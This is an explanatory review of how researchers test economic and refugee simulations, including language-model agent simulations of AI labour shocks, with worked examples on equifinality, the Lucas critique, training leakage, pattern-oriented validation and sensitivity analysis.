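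With three answers, the probability can only be 0, a third, two-thirds or 1. If GPT-3.5 would answer yes 5% of the time, all three answers will be no in 86% of cases, and then nobody of that type acts. In most of the other cases, a third of them act at the same time. More queries allow finer probabilities, and asking six times instead of three improved the results. But everyone of the same type still has the same probability, which adds to the problem of simulated people differing too little, described earlier.

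In the first of two tests, Chopra and colleagues compared simulated changes in the share of people working or looking for work with official figures for the city's five boroughs, from December 2020 to March 2021. The match improved as they added details about the pandemic and the payments to the prompt, but the correlation was positive in only three boroughs.

In the second test, the researchers calibrated the whole simulation and forecast unemployment over the following 80 weeks. The average squared error was 24.6 for the archetypes, 41.1 for 8.4 million agents with hand-written rules, and 57.0 for 300 agents who each had their own queries. If these are squared percentage points, the typical misses were about 5.0, 6.4 and 7.5 points, and even the smallest is larger than the whole rise in unemployment in the network model. The comparison has no simple baseline, such as assuming that last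 month's rate continues. The equation for unemployment also includes the official history of unemployment claims, which already contains much of the answer. Leakage is possible too, because GPT-3.5 was trained on text written during the pandemic. The researchers describe such contamination as an unsolved problem.

Even a perfect score for the pandemic simulation would be little evidence that the method works for an AI shock. In the pandemic simulation, the language model answers for workers who decide whether they are willing to work. In an AI shock, most people out of work would be willing, and employers would make the decisions. Researchers could in principle ask the model to answer for types of firm, such as a 40-person accountancy practice with a new AI system, but nobody has tested whether a language model predicts how such firms hire.

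### Resist, migrate, upgrade or exit

The third simulation, from *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is directly about AI. It simulates 1,000 Chinese workers over five rounds, each representing a year. Workers have one of four kinds of occupation (routine, manual, cognitive or managerial) and low, medium or high exposure to AI. Each year a language model, GLM-4-Flash, receives a description of each worker and replies with one word: *resist* (stay put), *migrate* (change occupation), *upgrade* (learn AI skills) or *exit* (leave work). Unemployed workers choose between seeking a job and remaining unemployed.

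Written rules then determine the outcomes. A successful upgrade raises the worker's wage by 21%, and a failed one lowers it by 5%. Workers in highly exposed jobs who resist lose 25% of their wage. Each year 3% of workers lose their jobs, and an unemployed worker who looks for a job has a 57% chance of finding one.

At the start of the simulation, the best-paid tenth of workers earned 5.27 times as much as the worst-paid tenth. After five years the ratio was 7.66. With three other language models it was between 8.78 and 9.82, so it rose with every model, but by different amounts. The number of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI fell from 180 to 1.

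The most useful test compared runs with and without AI, and with workers who chose at random:

| How workers choose | Pay ratio after five years, with AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 7.31 | 6.40 |
| At random | 5.68 | 5.77 |

These are averages of 30 runs. When the language model made the choices, the ratio rose by about 2.0 with AI and 1.1 without it, so more than half of the widening would have happened without AI. Much of that probably comes from the reward for upgrading, because a worker who succeeds every year earns 2.6 times as much after five years. With random choices, AI made almost no difference. The effect of AI therefore depends on how the language model reacts to the prompt. The prompt is far from neutral, because it tells workers in highly exposed jobs that AI is rapidly replacing them and that they feel anxious every day.

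Some of the rules rest on weak evidence. Hu, Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could put 54% of Chinese jobs at risk over the coming decades. They use this figure as the chance that a worker in a highly exposed job migrates or exits, although it estimates how many jobs are at risk, not how workers respond. If that chance applies every year, the rule alone would reduce 180 such workers to about four in five years, regardless of the language model's output. The 25% pay cut for those who stay comes from a study of people who had lost their jobs.

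The researchers compare only the starting population with real data. Its mix of ages and occupations is within 5 percentage points of the official figures, and its wages are within 5%. This shows they built the population correctly, but it doesn't test what the workers do next. The simulation has no firms or vacancies, so workers can move into management even if no one needs another manager. The researchers call the results evidence about mechanisms, not validated forecasts.

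They also tested a training subsidy for workers earning under 80,000 yuan a year. Between 93 and 97% of eligible workers took part each year, and the pay ratio ended somewhat lower than without the subsidy. This take-up is extremely high, so a ministry that budgeted on this basis would probably overestimate the benefits.

### What payroll records and registers show

Researchers can now check parts of these simulations, because AI has been spreading through workplaces for four years. The most recent evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the US payroll company ADP. Its August 2026 revision follows 3.5 to 5 million workers up to June 2026.

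They find no economy-wide job loss. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them instead of to help with them.

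Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 after an adjustment for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. Graduates might be struggling for other reasons, or AI might be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, in which case the adjustment hides part of the effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

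Humlum and Vestergaard's March 2026 update links their Danish surveys to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compare workers who use chatbots with similar workers who don't, before and after ChatGPT. They rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%, even though many users report saving time. They also find the same fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut young workers more than other workplaces did.

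The two studies therefore agree about the decline and disagree about whether AI is responsible. Both could be partly right. A marketing agency that avoids AI can still lose work when its clients write their own copy with a chatbot, and may then stop hiring graduates. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would miss that effect, because it falls on both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise similar problems, including that firms may change their hiring before they adopt AI. The Danish data also end 18 months earlier. But if AI were directly replacing young workers, the firms that invested most in it should show some sign of this, and in Denmark they showed none.

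Exposure scores have had little success so far in predicting total employment by occupation. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) compared its scores with US employment changes from 2023 to 2024 for 296 occupation-region pairs and found only a weak signal. It suggests that adoption had not gone far enough for the losses to appear. If so, the comparison could not have shown the scores to be wrong. It also reports that finance jobs fell by 6.1% in the San Francisco area in early 2025, compared with 1.4% in Seattle, where it expects AI to arrive later. However, it notes that interest rates also affect finance.

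### Which simulated outcomes these records can test

The payroll data can already rule out some simulations. A simulation that produces large job losses across the American economy by mid-2026 is wrong, regardless of its results for later years. One that spreads the losses evenly across age groups is probably wrong too.

How jobs disappear is a harder test, and the network model does badly on it. When its target for an occupation falls, the occupation sheds workers through extra dismissals, while vacancies keep opening at the basic rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find nearly the opposite for young workers. Hiring fell, and dismissals and resignations together fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. They also cite some evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, and a larger shock might bring more dismissals everywhere. The difference between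 dismissals and reduced hiring matters for policy because unemployment benefit often depends on having had a job. It would help the network model's dismissed workers but not a graduate whom no firm has hired. The model cannot represent that graduate, because it defines each worker by their last occupation. A modeller could add ages and new entrants, and then check hiring and departures separately.

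The records also count against some of the wage rules. In the American data, employers have changed how many people they employ rather than basic pay. The Danish results make a general 21% reward for learning to use AI look doubtful, because even daily chatbot users had no measurable gain. The simulation by Hu, Wu and colleagues is of China, so these records don't refute it, but similar records from China could.

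Danish registers can also be used to test the routes between occupations. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation, especially in IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. If AI makes some occupations easier to enter, the network model's probabilities from 2010 to 2017 are out of date, and a modeller could measure by how much.

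The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* continues to track employment in the ADP data by age and exposure to AI. Lee proposes competitions in which teams forecast outcomes such as employment by occupation, and organisers score the forecasts as the figures come in. Developers of the simulations described here could enter if they added dates and the relevant age groups to the output.

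We still can't check whether simulated households change their spending realistically after an AI labour shock. *AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated economy in which households, firms, a bank and a government trade in linked markets for labour and goods, so one lost job can reduce a shop's sales and lead to another. But the paper evaluates the research assistant built on top of the simulator, including the quality of its ideas and how useful economists find it. It doesn't show that the simulated households cut their spending as real ones would. Payroll data can't show this for an AI shock either, because AI has not caused an economy-wide job loss for spending to respond to.

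## Why a good fit to past crises may not carry over to a new one

Planners have no record of the next war or of mass job losses from AI, so they turn to models that did well on past events, as Flee did in simulating how refugees spread across camps in earlier wars. Such a model can still fail in a new crisis for three reasons. Another model may fit the old records just as well and give a very different forecast. A new policy may change how people behave. Or the model may leave out something that matters in the new crisis, in which case changing its settings won't help.

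### Two rules that fit the same records

Suppose a region has been through two crises, and researchers have rated their severity, s, as 1 and 2. One modeller proposes rule A, under which people respond only to the danger:

share who flee = 0.11 × s

Another proposes rule B. Here the danger drives out a share of 0.09 × s, and other people then copy those who leave. The copying adds 0.1 × s × the share who flee, so people copy more readily when the danger is greater. Solving for the share gives:

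share who flee = 0.09s / (1 − 0.1s)

| Severity | Rule A | Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 33% | 38.6% |
| 5 | 55% | 90% |

Aid workers recorded that 10.5% of people fled in the first crisis and 22.3% in the second, and either figure could be off by a tenth. Both rules fit these records. If the region has a million people and the next crisis has a severity of 5, rule A forecasts 550,000 refugees and rule B forecasts 900,000. The average of the two forecasts, 725,000, matches neither rule.

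This is equifinality, which also appeared earlier when Flee scored better with poor forecasts of the fighting than with the real record. *A theoretical framework for conducting multi-level studies of complex social systems* (2013) lists as an open question in agent-based modelling how to choose between models that all generate valid data. Another mild crisis would not help much, because the rules barely differ at low severity. Interviews with refugees could distinguish them, as long as people can say why they left. Under rule B, a tenth of those who fled the first crisis and a fifth of those who fled the second left because others did, whereas under rule A nobody did.

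When agents run on a language model, the modeller describes their rules in ordinary words. Two language models can interpret the same description differently and so produce different behaviour. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) takes the usual precautions, such as comparing candidate rules and testing how sensitive the results are, and also estimates how uncertain a rule's effect is when a language model carries it out.

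### When a policy changes behaviour

Suppose that rule A is correct and that many crises have confirmed it. The government then announces that it will close the border on Friday. Families who would have waited leave on Wednesday instead. The figure of 0.11 no longer applies, because it described people who expected the border to stay open.

The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He criticised the large statistical models that economists used to compare policies, and especially the conclusion that a country could keep unemployment down for good by accepting higher inflation. The equations in these models summarise people's decisions, which are based partly on what they expect. If a policy changes their expectations, it also changes the equations used to evaluate it.

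"Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (Lucas, 1976) uses household spending as an example. Households spend a fixed share of what they regard as their lasting income, and they judge what will last from how their income has behaved before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they spend 90% of lasting income, value next year's money at 95% of this year's, and have learned that 40% of any unexpected rise will last. When their income rises by $1,000, they spend an extra $387 that year, and a modeller who fits an equation to past data will find that figure. If the government then sends each household $1,000 and makes clear that it will do so only once, households treat this as $50 of lasting income and spend an extra $45. If the government instead promises $1,000 every year and they believe it, they spend an extra $900. The fitted equation predicts $387 in both cases.

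Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over the next few months, because forecasters kept refitting their equations and correcting for recent errors as behaviour drifted. He concluded that short-term success "provides no evidence of the accuracy to be expected from simulations" of new policies. He also thought that people usually adapt slowly, so a policy change that would ruin a five-year forecast may leave next month's forecast accurate. This is somewhat reassuring for an aid agency, though a border announcement can change behaviour overnight. It is less reassuring for a labour ministry, because a retraining grant is meant to change how people move between occupations, which a simulation takes from past data.

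With language-model agents, the modeller can put the new policy in the prompt and let each agent react to it, which removes the fixed equation. The forecast then depends on whether the language model can predict how people react to policies they have never experienced, and the evidence so far is discouraging. General language models badly misjudged the size of experimental effects in the tests of Chiron, and in a simulation of a training subsidy in China, almost every eligible worker took it up.

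### Errors that no setting can repair

Suppose instead that the crisis of severity 5 destroys the region's only bridge, and 20% of people get out. Rule A gives 20% only if the modeller cuts its slope from 0.11 to 0.04. It would then give 4% and 8% for the first two crises, less than half of what aid workers recorded. No settings of rule B match all three crises either, and neither rule represents the loss of the bridge.

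A model can be wrong in its structure as well as its settings, which Thompson and Smith (2019) call structural model error in *Escape from model-land*. A modeller can put a range around a numerical setting, but Thompson and Smith see no clear way to assign probabilities to all the models that somebody could have written. One of their examples is the financial crisis of 2007–8. Many central banks used models of the economy without a financial sector, so a banking collapse may have been impossible in those models.

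Small errors in a model's equations can matter too. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting point can grow into a huge one, which is known as the butterfly effect. Modellers deal with this by running the model from many slightly different starting points. Thompson and Smith call the equivalent problem with equations the "Hawkmoth Effect". Slightly wrong equations can eventually produce wildly wrong forecasts, and running them from many starting points does not reveal the problem. Their mathematics concerns chaotic systems, and nobody has shown that flight from a war is one. Still, a social model can be just as sensitive. In Granovetter's model of a crowd, changing one person's threshold for joining turned a riot of 100 people into a riot of one.

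Thompson and Smith distinguish between two kinds of forecasting. A weather forecaster can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened and learn where the model goes wrong. Someone who asks what would happen to the euro if Greece left it has no such record, and has to rely on expert judgement about whether the model is good enough. Planning for a rare crisis is mostly of this second kind. Thompson and Smith also argue that adding the missing part after each surprise doesn't solve the problem, and warn that extra detail can even make a model less accurate. The expanded model may still leave out whatever matters most in the next crisis.

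### What a model's error bars include

The records in the invented region leave some doubt about the slope of rule A. Any slope between 0.100 and 0.115 stays within a tenth of both records, so a careful modeller would forecast that between 50% and 58% of people will flee at severity 5. Rule B gives 90%, far outside that range. A modeller who thinks of rule B can include it and report a much wider range, but error bars can only cover models that somebody has written down, which leaves out the announcement about the border and the missing bridge.

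Real projections have the same limitation, as Susmann and Raftery (2024) acknowledge in *Bayesian Projection of Refugee and Asylum Seeker Populations*. They project the number of refugees and asylum seekers from 35 countries with ongoing crises. In their model, the number grows along an S-shaped curve, peaks, and then declines along another curve. The model learns typical growth and decline rates from all past crises together, adjusts them to each country's record, and produces a range for each future year.

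The method was tested by hiding all data after a cutoff year. For projections one year ahead, the 80% ranges contained the true figure 94% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. For projections from 2011 to 2021, the 80% ranges contained 10 of the 13 true figures, and the 95% ranges contained 11. These are decent results for so few countries. But the tests left out every country where a new crisis began after the cutoff, which are the cases an aid agency most needs to know about. At five and ten years, the central projections were also no better overall than the UN's rule of thumb that two-thirds of refugees return within five years.

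Susmann and Raftery write that their uncertainty estimates "are conditional on the model specification", which means the ranges hold if future crises have the same shape as past ones. They say climate change could alter that shape, and they describe the assumption that every crisis eventually ends as optimistic. The ranges therefore cover uncertainty about the settings of one model, which is only part of the problem of equifinality. They don't cover the possibility that behaviour changes or that the model's structure is wrong.

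Climate scientists have dealt with this by using their own judgment to lower their confidence in the range their models gave. Thompson and Smith describe how the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, took the models' 90% range for global temperature in 2100 and judged that the real temperature had about a one-in-three chance of falling outside it, rather than one in ten. A refugee planner could make the same kind of adjustment, but would have much less evidence for deciding how large it should be.

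### A new railway in San Francisco

Some extrapolations have worked. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* how he forecast the number of commuters who would use BART, an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. The standard tool of the time, the gravity model, estimated the flow of travellers between zones of a city from the size of the zones and the travel time between them. It was of little use for a form of transport that did not exist yet. McFadden's team surveyed individual commuters and modelled how each one chose between the available options.

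His type of model gives every option a score, V, which is a weighted sum of features such as cost and waiting time. The chance that a person picks an option is:

chance = e^V / (sum of e^V over all the options)

If the car scores 0 and the bus scores −1, the formula gives 73% of people driving and 27% taking the bus. If a train with a score of −2 then opens, the shares become 67% for the car, 24% for the bus and 9% for the train. The modeller can estimate the weights from trips that people already make, and then needs only the train's fares and times to add it. Flee's rule for choosing a camp has the same form, with distance as the main feature.

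McFadden's team interviewed people before the railway opened and went back to the same people in 1975:

| Journeys to work | Forecast | Actual | Error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%, so the model's forecast was a remarkable success. The model did less well on the other rows. It put about 4% of commuters in the wrong row, and nearly all of them drove alone when the model predicted they would share a car or take the bus.

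McFadden admits that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, which should have made the BART forecast too high. Something else must have lowered the forecast, most likely the excess of bus passengers. The formula may have contributed to that excess. It makes a new option take people from the existing ones in proportion to their shares, whereas a train probably takes more of its passengers from buses than from cars. The model would then predict too many bus passengers and too few drivers, as it did here.

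### Britain's lockdown slump

*Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020), released on 21 May 2020, two months into Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown, forecast that GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than in the last quarter of 2019. In August, the national statistics office put the fall at 22.1%. A table in a later paper by the same team swaps these figures, but 21.5% is the forecast in the May 2020 paper.

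Other forecasters did worse, though by less than the team's comparison suggests. The median forecast from banks and research institutes was a fall of 16.6% from the first quarter, when GDP had already dropped by about 2%. That is a fall of about 18% from the end of 2019. The Bank of England forecast too large a fall, 25% according to the team's first paper and 30% according to its later ones.

The model contains 55 industries and a single typical household, so it is not a simulated population. Each simulated day, industries hire or dismiss workers, order supplies and produce as much as their workers, stocks and customers allow. The main difficulty was deciding what happens when a supplier closes. In one standard approach, any missing input halts production, so closing restaurants would stop steelmaking, because steel companies have canteens. The researchers instead asked industry analysts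 which inputs each industry could do without for two months. Steelmakers, for example, could go that long without restaurants but not without iron or energy.

The researchers set the size of the shock to each industry by multiplying the share of its work that people could not do from home by the share that was not essential. If 60% of an industry's workers could not work from home and half of its work was non-essential, it lost 30% of its labour. The direct losses came to about 17% of output, and supply-chain effects and lower spending raised the total fall to almost 27% at its worst.

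Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, examined how much of the success was luck. Their original forecast missed the total by 0.6 percentage points but missed individual industries by an average of 13.5 points. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out. An updated version of the model, which did about as well on the total, had car factories running at 63% of their normal level, when the real figure was just over 20%. It had airlines at about 50%, against 3% in reality. Errors also cancelled between types of spending, as Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model*, show for the updated version:

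| Change from the end of 2019 | Model | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household spending | −21.3% | −25.3% |
| Investment | −29.7% | −26.3% |
| Exports | −27.8% | −23.3% |
| Imports | −23.9% | −30.6% |

Some luck in the inputs also helped. The researchers couldn't get the British list of essential industries, so they used Italy's. It worked better than a literal reading of the British rules, because many British firms, including carmakers, closed without being told to.

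In the 2021 post-mortem, the team also ran 30 combinations of six shocks and five assumptions about missing inputs. Most missed the total by up to 10 points in either direction, and two produced a slump of about 50%. Several combinations came close to the actual total, some with a severe shock and flexible production and others with a milder shock and rigid production. Because different mixes can give similar totals (equifinality again), the accurate total does not prove that the model had the right mix. The team did have some evidence for its choice before the outcome was known, because the version in which every input is essential did not match unemployment claims from Washington state and Texas in April 2020.

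### What the two forecasts had in common

Both teams began with measurements of the people or industries they were modelling. McFadden surveyed commuters in the area the railway would serve, and Pichler and colleagues used national accounts, a survey of inventories and the analysts' ratings. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) argues that data on individual agents reduce the number of arbitrary assumptions, and these two cases support that. Such data could replace assumptions like the guessed daily chance of leaving a town in Flee.

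The models could also represent the new element in terms they already had. Commuters who had never seen BART had still weighed cost against waiting time, and the model could describe the railway by both. The lockdown was unprecedented, but it reached each industry as a loss of workers and customers. Neither event changed the underlying behaviour much, which is why the Lucas critique mattered little. Steelmakers need iron whatever the government announces, and the forecast covered only a matter of weeks, so firms had little time to reorganise.

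Pichler and colleagues had no earlier pandemic to tune their model to. Even afterwards, they chose not to fit most of its settings to the one pandemic they had, because fitting to a single case would almost certainly lead to overfitting. Suleimenova and colleagues left Flee's settings untuned for a similar reason.

Finally, others had already decided much of what the forecasters would otherwise have had to guess. The railway was under construction. The lockdown had started, more than half of the quarter had passed, and the government reopened the economy roughly as the team's main scenario assumed. A planner who wants to know how refugees will divide among camps when a third one opens is in a fairly similar position, because the new camp's distance and size are known. A planner has to guess more when estimating how many people will flee a war that has not begun, or how many jobs AI will remove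 by 2035.

These two cases are also remembered successes, so they do not show how often forecasts made under the same conditions fail. Voulgaris (2017), in *Optimism Bias in Ridership and Cost Forecasts*, notes that several studies found passenger forecasts for rail projects around the world to be too high. The official forecast of 15% for BART is more typical than McFadden's 6.3%.

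## Ways to check a simulation when the outcome is unknown

McFadden's forecast for BART and the forecast of Britain's lockdown slump became well regarded after people could compare them with actual passenger numbers and output. An agency planning for a war that has not begun has to decide how far to trust its simulation without such data. It can check the simulation in several ways, but many developers of language-model agents rely on the weakest one.

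Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 simulations in which language-model agents interact, found in a March 2025 search. In 22 of them, the main test was subjective. Either raters found the agents' behaviour plausible, or the researchers argued that the result resembled a familiar social pattern. Fifteen of those had no other kind of test. About half of the 35 studies made some comparison with human data or an established model. One person classified all the studies, so a few may be misclassified, and the field has grown since the search.

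### Why looking believable is weak evidence

Suppose a simulated nurse says she will stay in the northern town because her mother cannot walk far. It would be just as believable if she said she was taking her children to the river on the first bus. The aid agency needs to know whether 20% or 60% of people like her will leave, and a rater cannot tell by reading the explanations one at a time.

Developers also train language models to produce text that people find natural, so we should expect high ratings whether or not the agents act like real people. Larooij and Törnberg cite research in which untrained raters struggled to tell generated text from human text. Statistical comparisons do show that the agents write at greater length and more politely than people do. Some studies use a language model as the rater, which is circular if it has the same faults as the agents.

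A test can use human data and still not measure the behavior the simulation is meant to study. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a simulated social network built to study the effects of a platform's algorithm. The algorithm affects what people share and whom they follow, so showing that the agents write like real users provides little evidence that the simulation captures those effects. For a refugee simulation, the important data are who left, when, and where they went.

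### Testing the parts

A planner may have no record of the whole event but often has records of its parts, such as the road map, travel speeds and how individuals choose. The simplest tests check the input for mistakes. *Model Input Verification of Large Scale Simulations* (2024) describes automatic checks on Flee's input files, which reject a negative population or a place that is not a conflict zone, a town or a camp. An error in the map can crash Flee or leave agents stuck in one place. Stuck agents are worse than a crash because they only lower the number of arrivals, which the planner may not notice.

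Other tests compare one part of a simulation with outside evidence. Suleimenova, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity-driven simulation development*, asked aid organisations and field researchers how fast refugees travel. They learned that people walk at 3 to 4 kilometres an hour at first and cover 30 to 40 an hour in shared vehicles, for about 12 hours a day. They then raised the simulation's limit on daily travel from 200 kilometres to 420. (The paper prints the speeds as kilometres per day, but this must be a mistake, because 420 kilometres is 12 hours at 35 kilometres an hour.)

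Modellers can test language-model agents in the same way, by comparing measurements of single agents, like those Baumann and Starnini made, with a survey of people in the region at risk.

Testing each part of a simulation separately can reveal a wrong rule or number, but it cannot show whether the parts work together correctly or whether the modeller left one out.

### Matching several patterns at once

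In *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems*, Grimm and colleagues (2005) recommend checking a model against several patterns at different levels, such as individual behaviour and the state of the whole population, because few wrong models will match them all.

Most of the examples come from ecology. In one, researchers compared three rules for how trout choose where to feed in a stream, using six patterns that biologists had observed in real trout. Only one rule reproduced all six. Under that rule, the fish weighed food against the danger of being eaten over a longer period.

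The same approach could distinguish rules A and B from the previous section, which fitted the same totals but gave different figures for how many people left because others did. The patterns have to be independent, though, so the number and percentage of people in each camp would count as one pattern.

Checking a simulation against well-known patterns has an extra problem when the agents are language models, because those patterns are probably in their training text. Fourteen of the studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review used such patterns as a main test, including the finding that most people have fewer friends than their friends do. Unpublished patterns, such as the family sizes in an aid agency's own registers, would be a better test.

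### Holding out a whole crisis or policy

A random tenth of the data set aside for testing comes from the same event as the rest. A harder test is to set aside all the data from different conditions, as Todd and Wolpin (2006) did in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. The Mexican government had begun paying poor families in randomly chosen villages to keep their children in school. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of family decisions without any data from after the payments began, then used it to predict the payments' effect. Their predictions broadly matched the experiment's results.

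This worked because children who go to school give up a wage, and those wages varied. The model could use that variation to estimate how families respond to the cost of schooling, which a payment for attendance lowers. McFadden's railway forecast worked in much the same way. The test also addresses Lucas's objection, because the policy was new to the families in the data.

For refugee movements, the equivalent is to hold out the data on an entire war. Suleimenova and colleagues came close to this when they ran Flee with the same default settings on four African conflicts. The average error was 0.26 for Burundi, 0.31 for Mali, 0.34 for the Central African Republic and 0.52 for South Sudan. In a fifth war, the error could be twice the lowest of these, or more. But the modellers had studied these wars for years and changed the model's rules after analysing all four. A stricter test would be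 for someone outside the team to withhold the data on a fifth war until the model was finished.

A test on a held-out crisis covers only the kind of change that crisis involved. For example, if a model passes a test on a war with open borders, it still hasn't been tested on a war with closed borders.

### Language models that cannot have read about the outcome

Holding out a crisis does not help if the language model was trained on reports of it, a problem called training leakage. One solution is to use a model trained only on text written before the crisis. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of models, each trained only on text available by a certain date, and used them to predict the next day's share returns from financial news. The predictions were about as profitable as those of a much larger ordinary model, so leakage seems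 to have given the ordinary model little advantage, at least in that task.

To test agents on how refugees fled Ukraine, a modeller would need a language model whose training text ended well before February 2022, because newspapers discussed a possible invasion for months beforehand. The prompt can also leak the answer, for example if a modeller who knows what happened lists Poland first among the options.

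A good score would show that the agents did not simply remember the event. But a planner would probably want to use a newer, stronger language model for the next war, and that model's accuracy would remain unknown. A poor score might reflect only the weakness of an old or small model.

Disguising the event is easier, but it is a weaker precaution because a language model might still recognise a famous war from the details. In a simulation of the world wars, one of the 35 studies in the review, Hua and colleagues checked what changed when the countries were no longer anonymous.

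### Comparing independently built models

Comparing two teams' simulations of the same scenario can reveal errors before the event happens, because if their answers differ, at least one is wrong. The gap between the answers also gives a minimum for the uncertainty. For example, the main forecasts of Britain's lockdown slump differed by about seven points or more, and the real fall lay between them.

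Agreement between models is harder to interpret because they may share mistakes. Huang and Unwin's Markov chain used Flee's probabilities of staying in a place, so any mistake in those probabilities would be in both models. In Bang and colleagues' study, the two best language models shared most of their large errors.

Comparing a simulation with an earlier one cannot make up for a missing test of the earlier one. Larooij and Törnberg report that Yu and colleagues built a cheaper version of a well-known simulated town and concluded that its agents were not obviously less believable than the originals. But the main evidence for the original town was also that its agents seemed believable.

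A fair comparison requires running the same experiment on both models, which is tedious when each team has its own software. *Automatic Reuse, Adaption, and Execution of Simulation Experiments via Provenance Patterns* (2021) describes software that automates this. The software records how researchers ran an experiment on one model and adapts the experiment to another. In one case, it took an analysis of an agent-based model of asylum routes to Europe and repeated it on a later version of the same model.

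### Changing the settings to see what matters

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a simulation's output changes when its settings change. A common measure, the Sobol index, is the share of the output's variance that comes from one setting. Suppose arrivals equal 3a + b, and a modeller varies a and b independently over the same range. Variance grows with the square of the multiplier, so a contributes nine times as much as b. The index is therefore 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b.

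Suleimenova and colleagues calculated these indices for Flee in the four African conflicts. They tried every combination of four values for each setting, which took 4,096 runs per conflict with six settings and 16,384 after they added a seventh. The chance of leaving a town, which was a guess, mattered most, so they replaced it with a rule that agents keep moving until they have recently travelled far enough to need a rest. They also changed the travel speeds and then repeated the analysis.

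| Setting | Average index before | Average index after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of leaving a town | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Chance of leaving a camp | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Maximum travel speed | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Chance of leaving a conflict zone | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Attractiveness of camps | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Attractiveness of conflict zones | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Walking speed (new) | – | 0.00 |

Averaged over all the combinations of settings, the error fell in all four wars. But the indices are shares of a total, so when one falls the others have to rise. The chance of leaving a camp now matters most, and the team left it as a guess because they had too little data on how long people stay. The index for travel speed also fell partly because the second round used a narrower range of speeds. The index for walking speed was exactly zero in every war, which is odd. Either walking speed makes no difference or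 the program does not use the setting as intended, and testing that part of the program alone would show which.

This analysis measured the effect of each setting on Flee's error, which requires a record of the real arrivals. Modellers without such a record can measure each setting's effect on the forecast instead. *VECMAtk* (Groen, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2020) did so for a simulation of COVID-19 in the London borough of Brent, using 15,121 combinations of six settings. For the first 20 days, five of the six had a significant effect on the number of deaths. After that, the forecast depended mainly on the infection rate and on how long people with mild cases stayed ill, so an official who saw this result would know to measure those two first.

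How important an input appears depends on how widely it is varied. Groen and colleagues let the infection rate vary 40-fold and the length of mild illness less than threefold, so it is not surprising that the infection rate came out as important.

Sudden jumps in a simulation's output can also distort the ranking of its settings. In *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions*, Wycoff (2023) tested a popular method that fits a smooth curve to a limited number of runs and ranks the settings by how steep the curve is. His test function jumps when one setting passes 0.5 and changes smoothly with the other. The method ranked the smooth setting first with 30 runs or fewer, but ranked the other first with 40 or more, because the curve gets steeper at the jump as the runs get closer together. Simulated crowds also jump, as in Granovetter's model, so a planner should ask whether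 the ranking changes when the modeller doubles the number of runs.

Cost is a serious obstacle for simulations with language-model agents. Larooij and Törnberg priced a small simulation in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions in each of 100 steps. At June 2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. At those prices, 16,384 runs, the number Flee needed for one war, would cost between $82,000 and $1.6 million with only 100 agents. This may be why most of the 35 studies rely on a single run, which cannot show how much the result varies by chance.

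Sensitivity analysis can show that a forecast depends on a guess, but it misses mechanisms that the simulation has no setting for, such as the loss of the bridge described in the previous section.

### Asking whether the answers contradict each other

Some tests need almost no human data. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) asked language models to rate on a six-point scale how harmful various claims were to particular groups. The models answered as a man, a woman and an average person.

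The weak test is whether the simulated rating for the average person lies between the ratings for two groups that make up the population, such as men and women. If men give a claim 2 and women give it 4, the average cannot be 5. Neumann and colleagues ran 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, and the ratings passed for at least 80% of the claims in only 12 of them.

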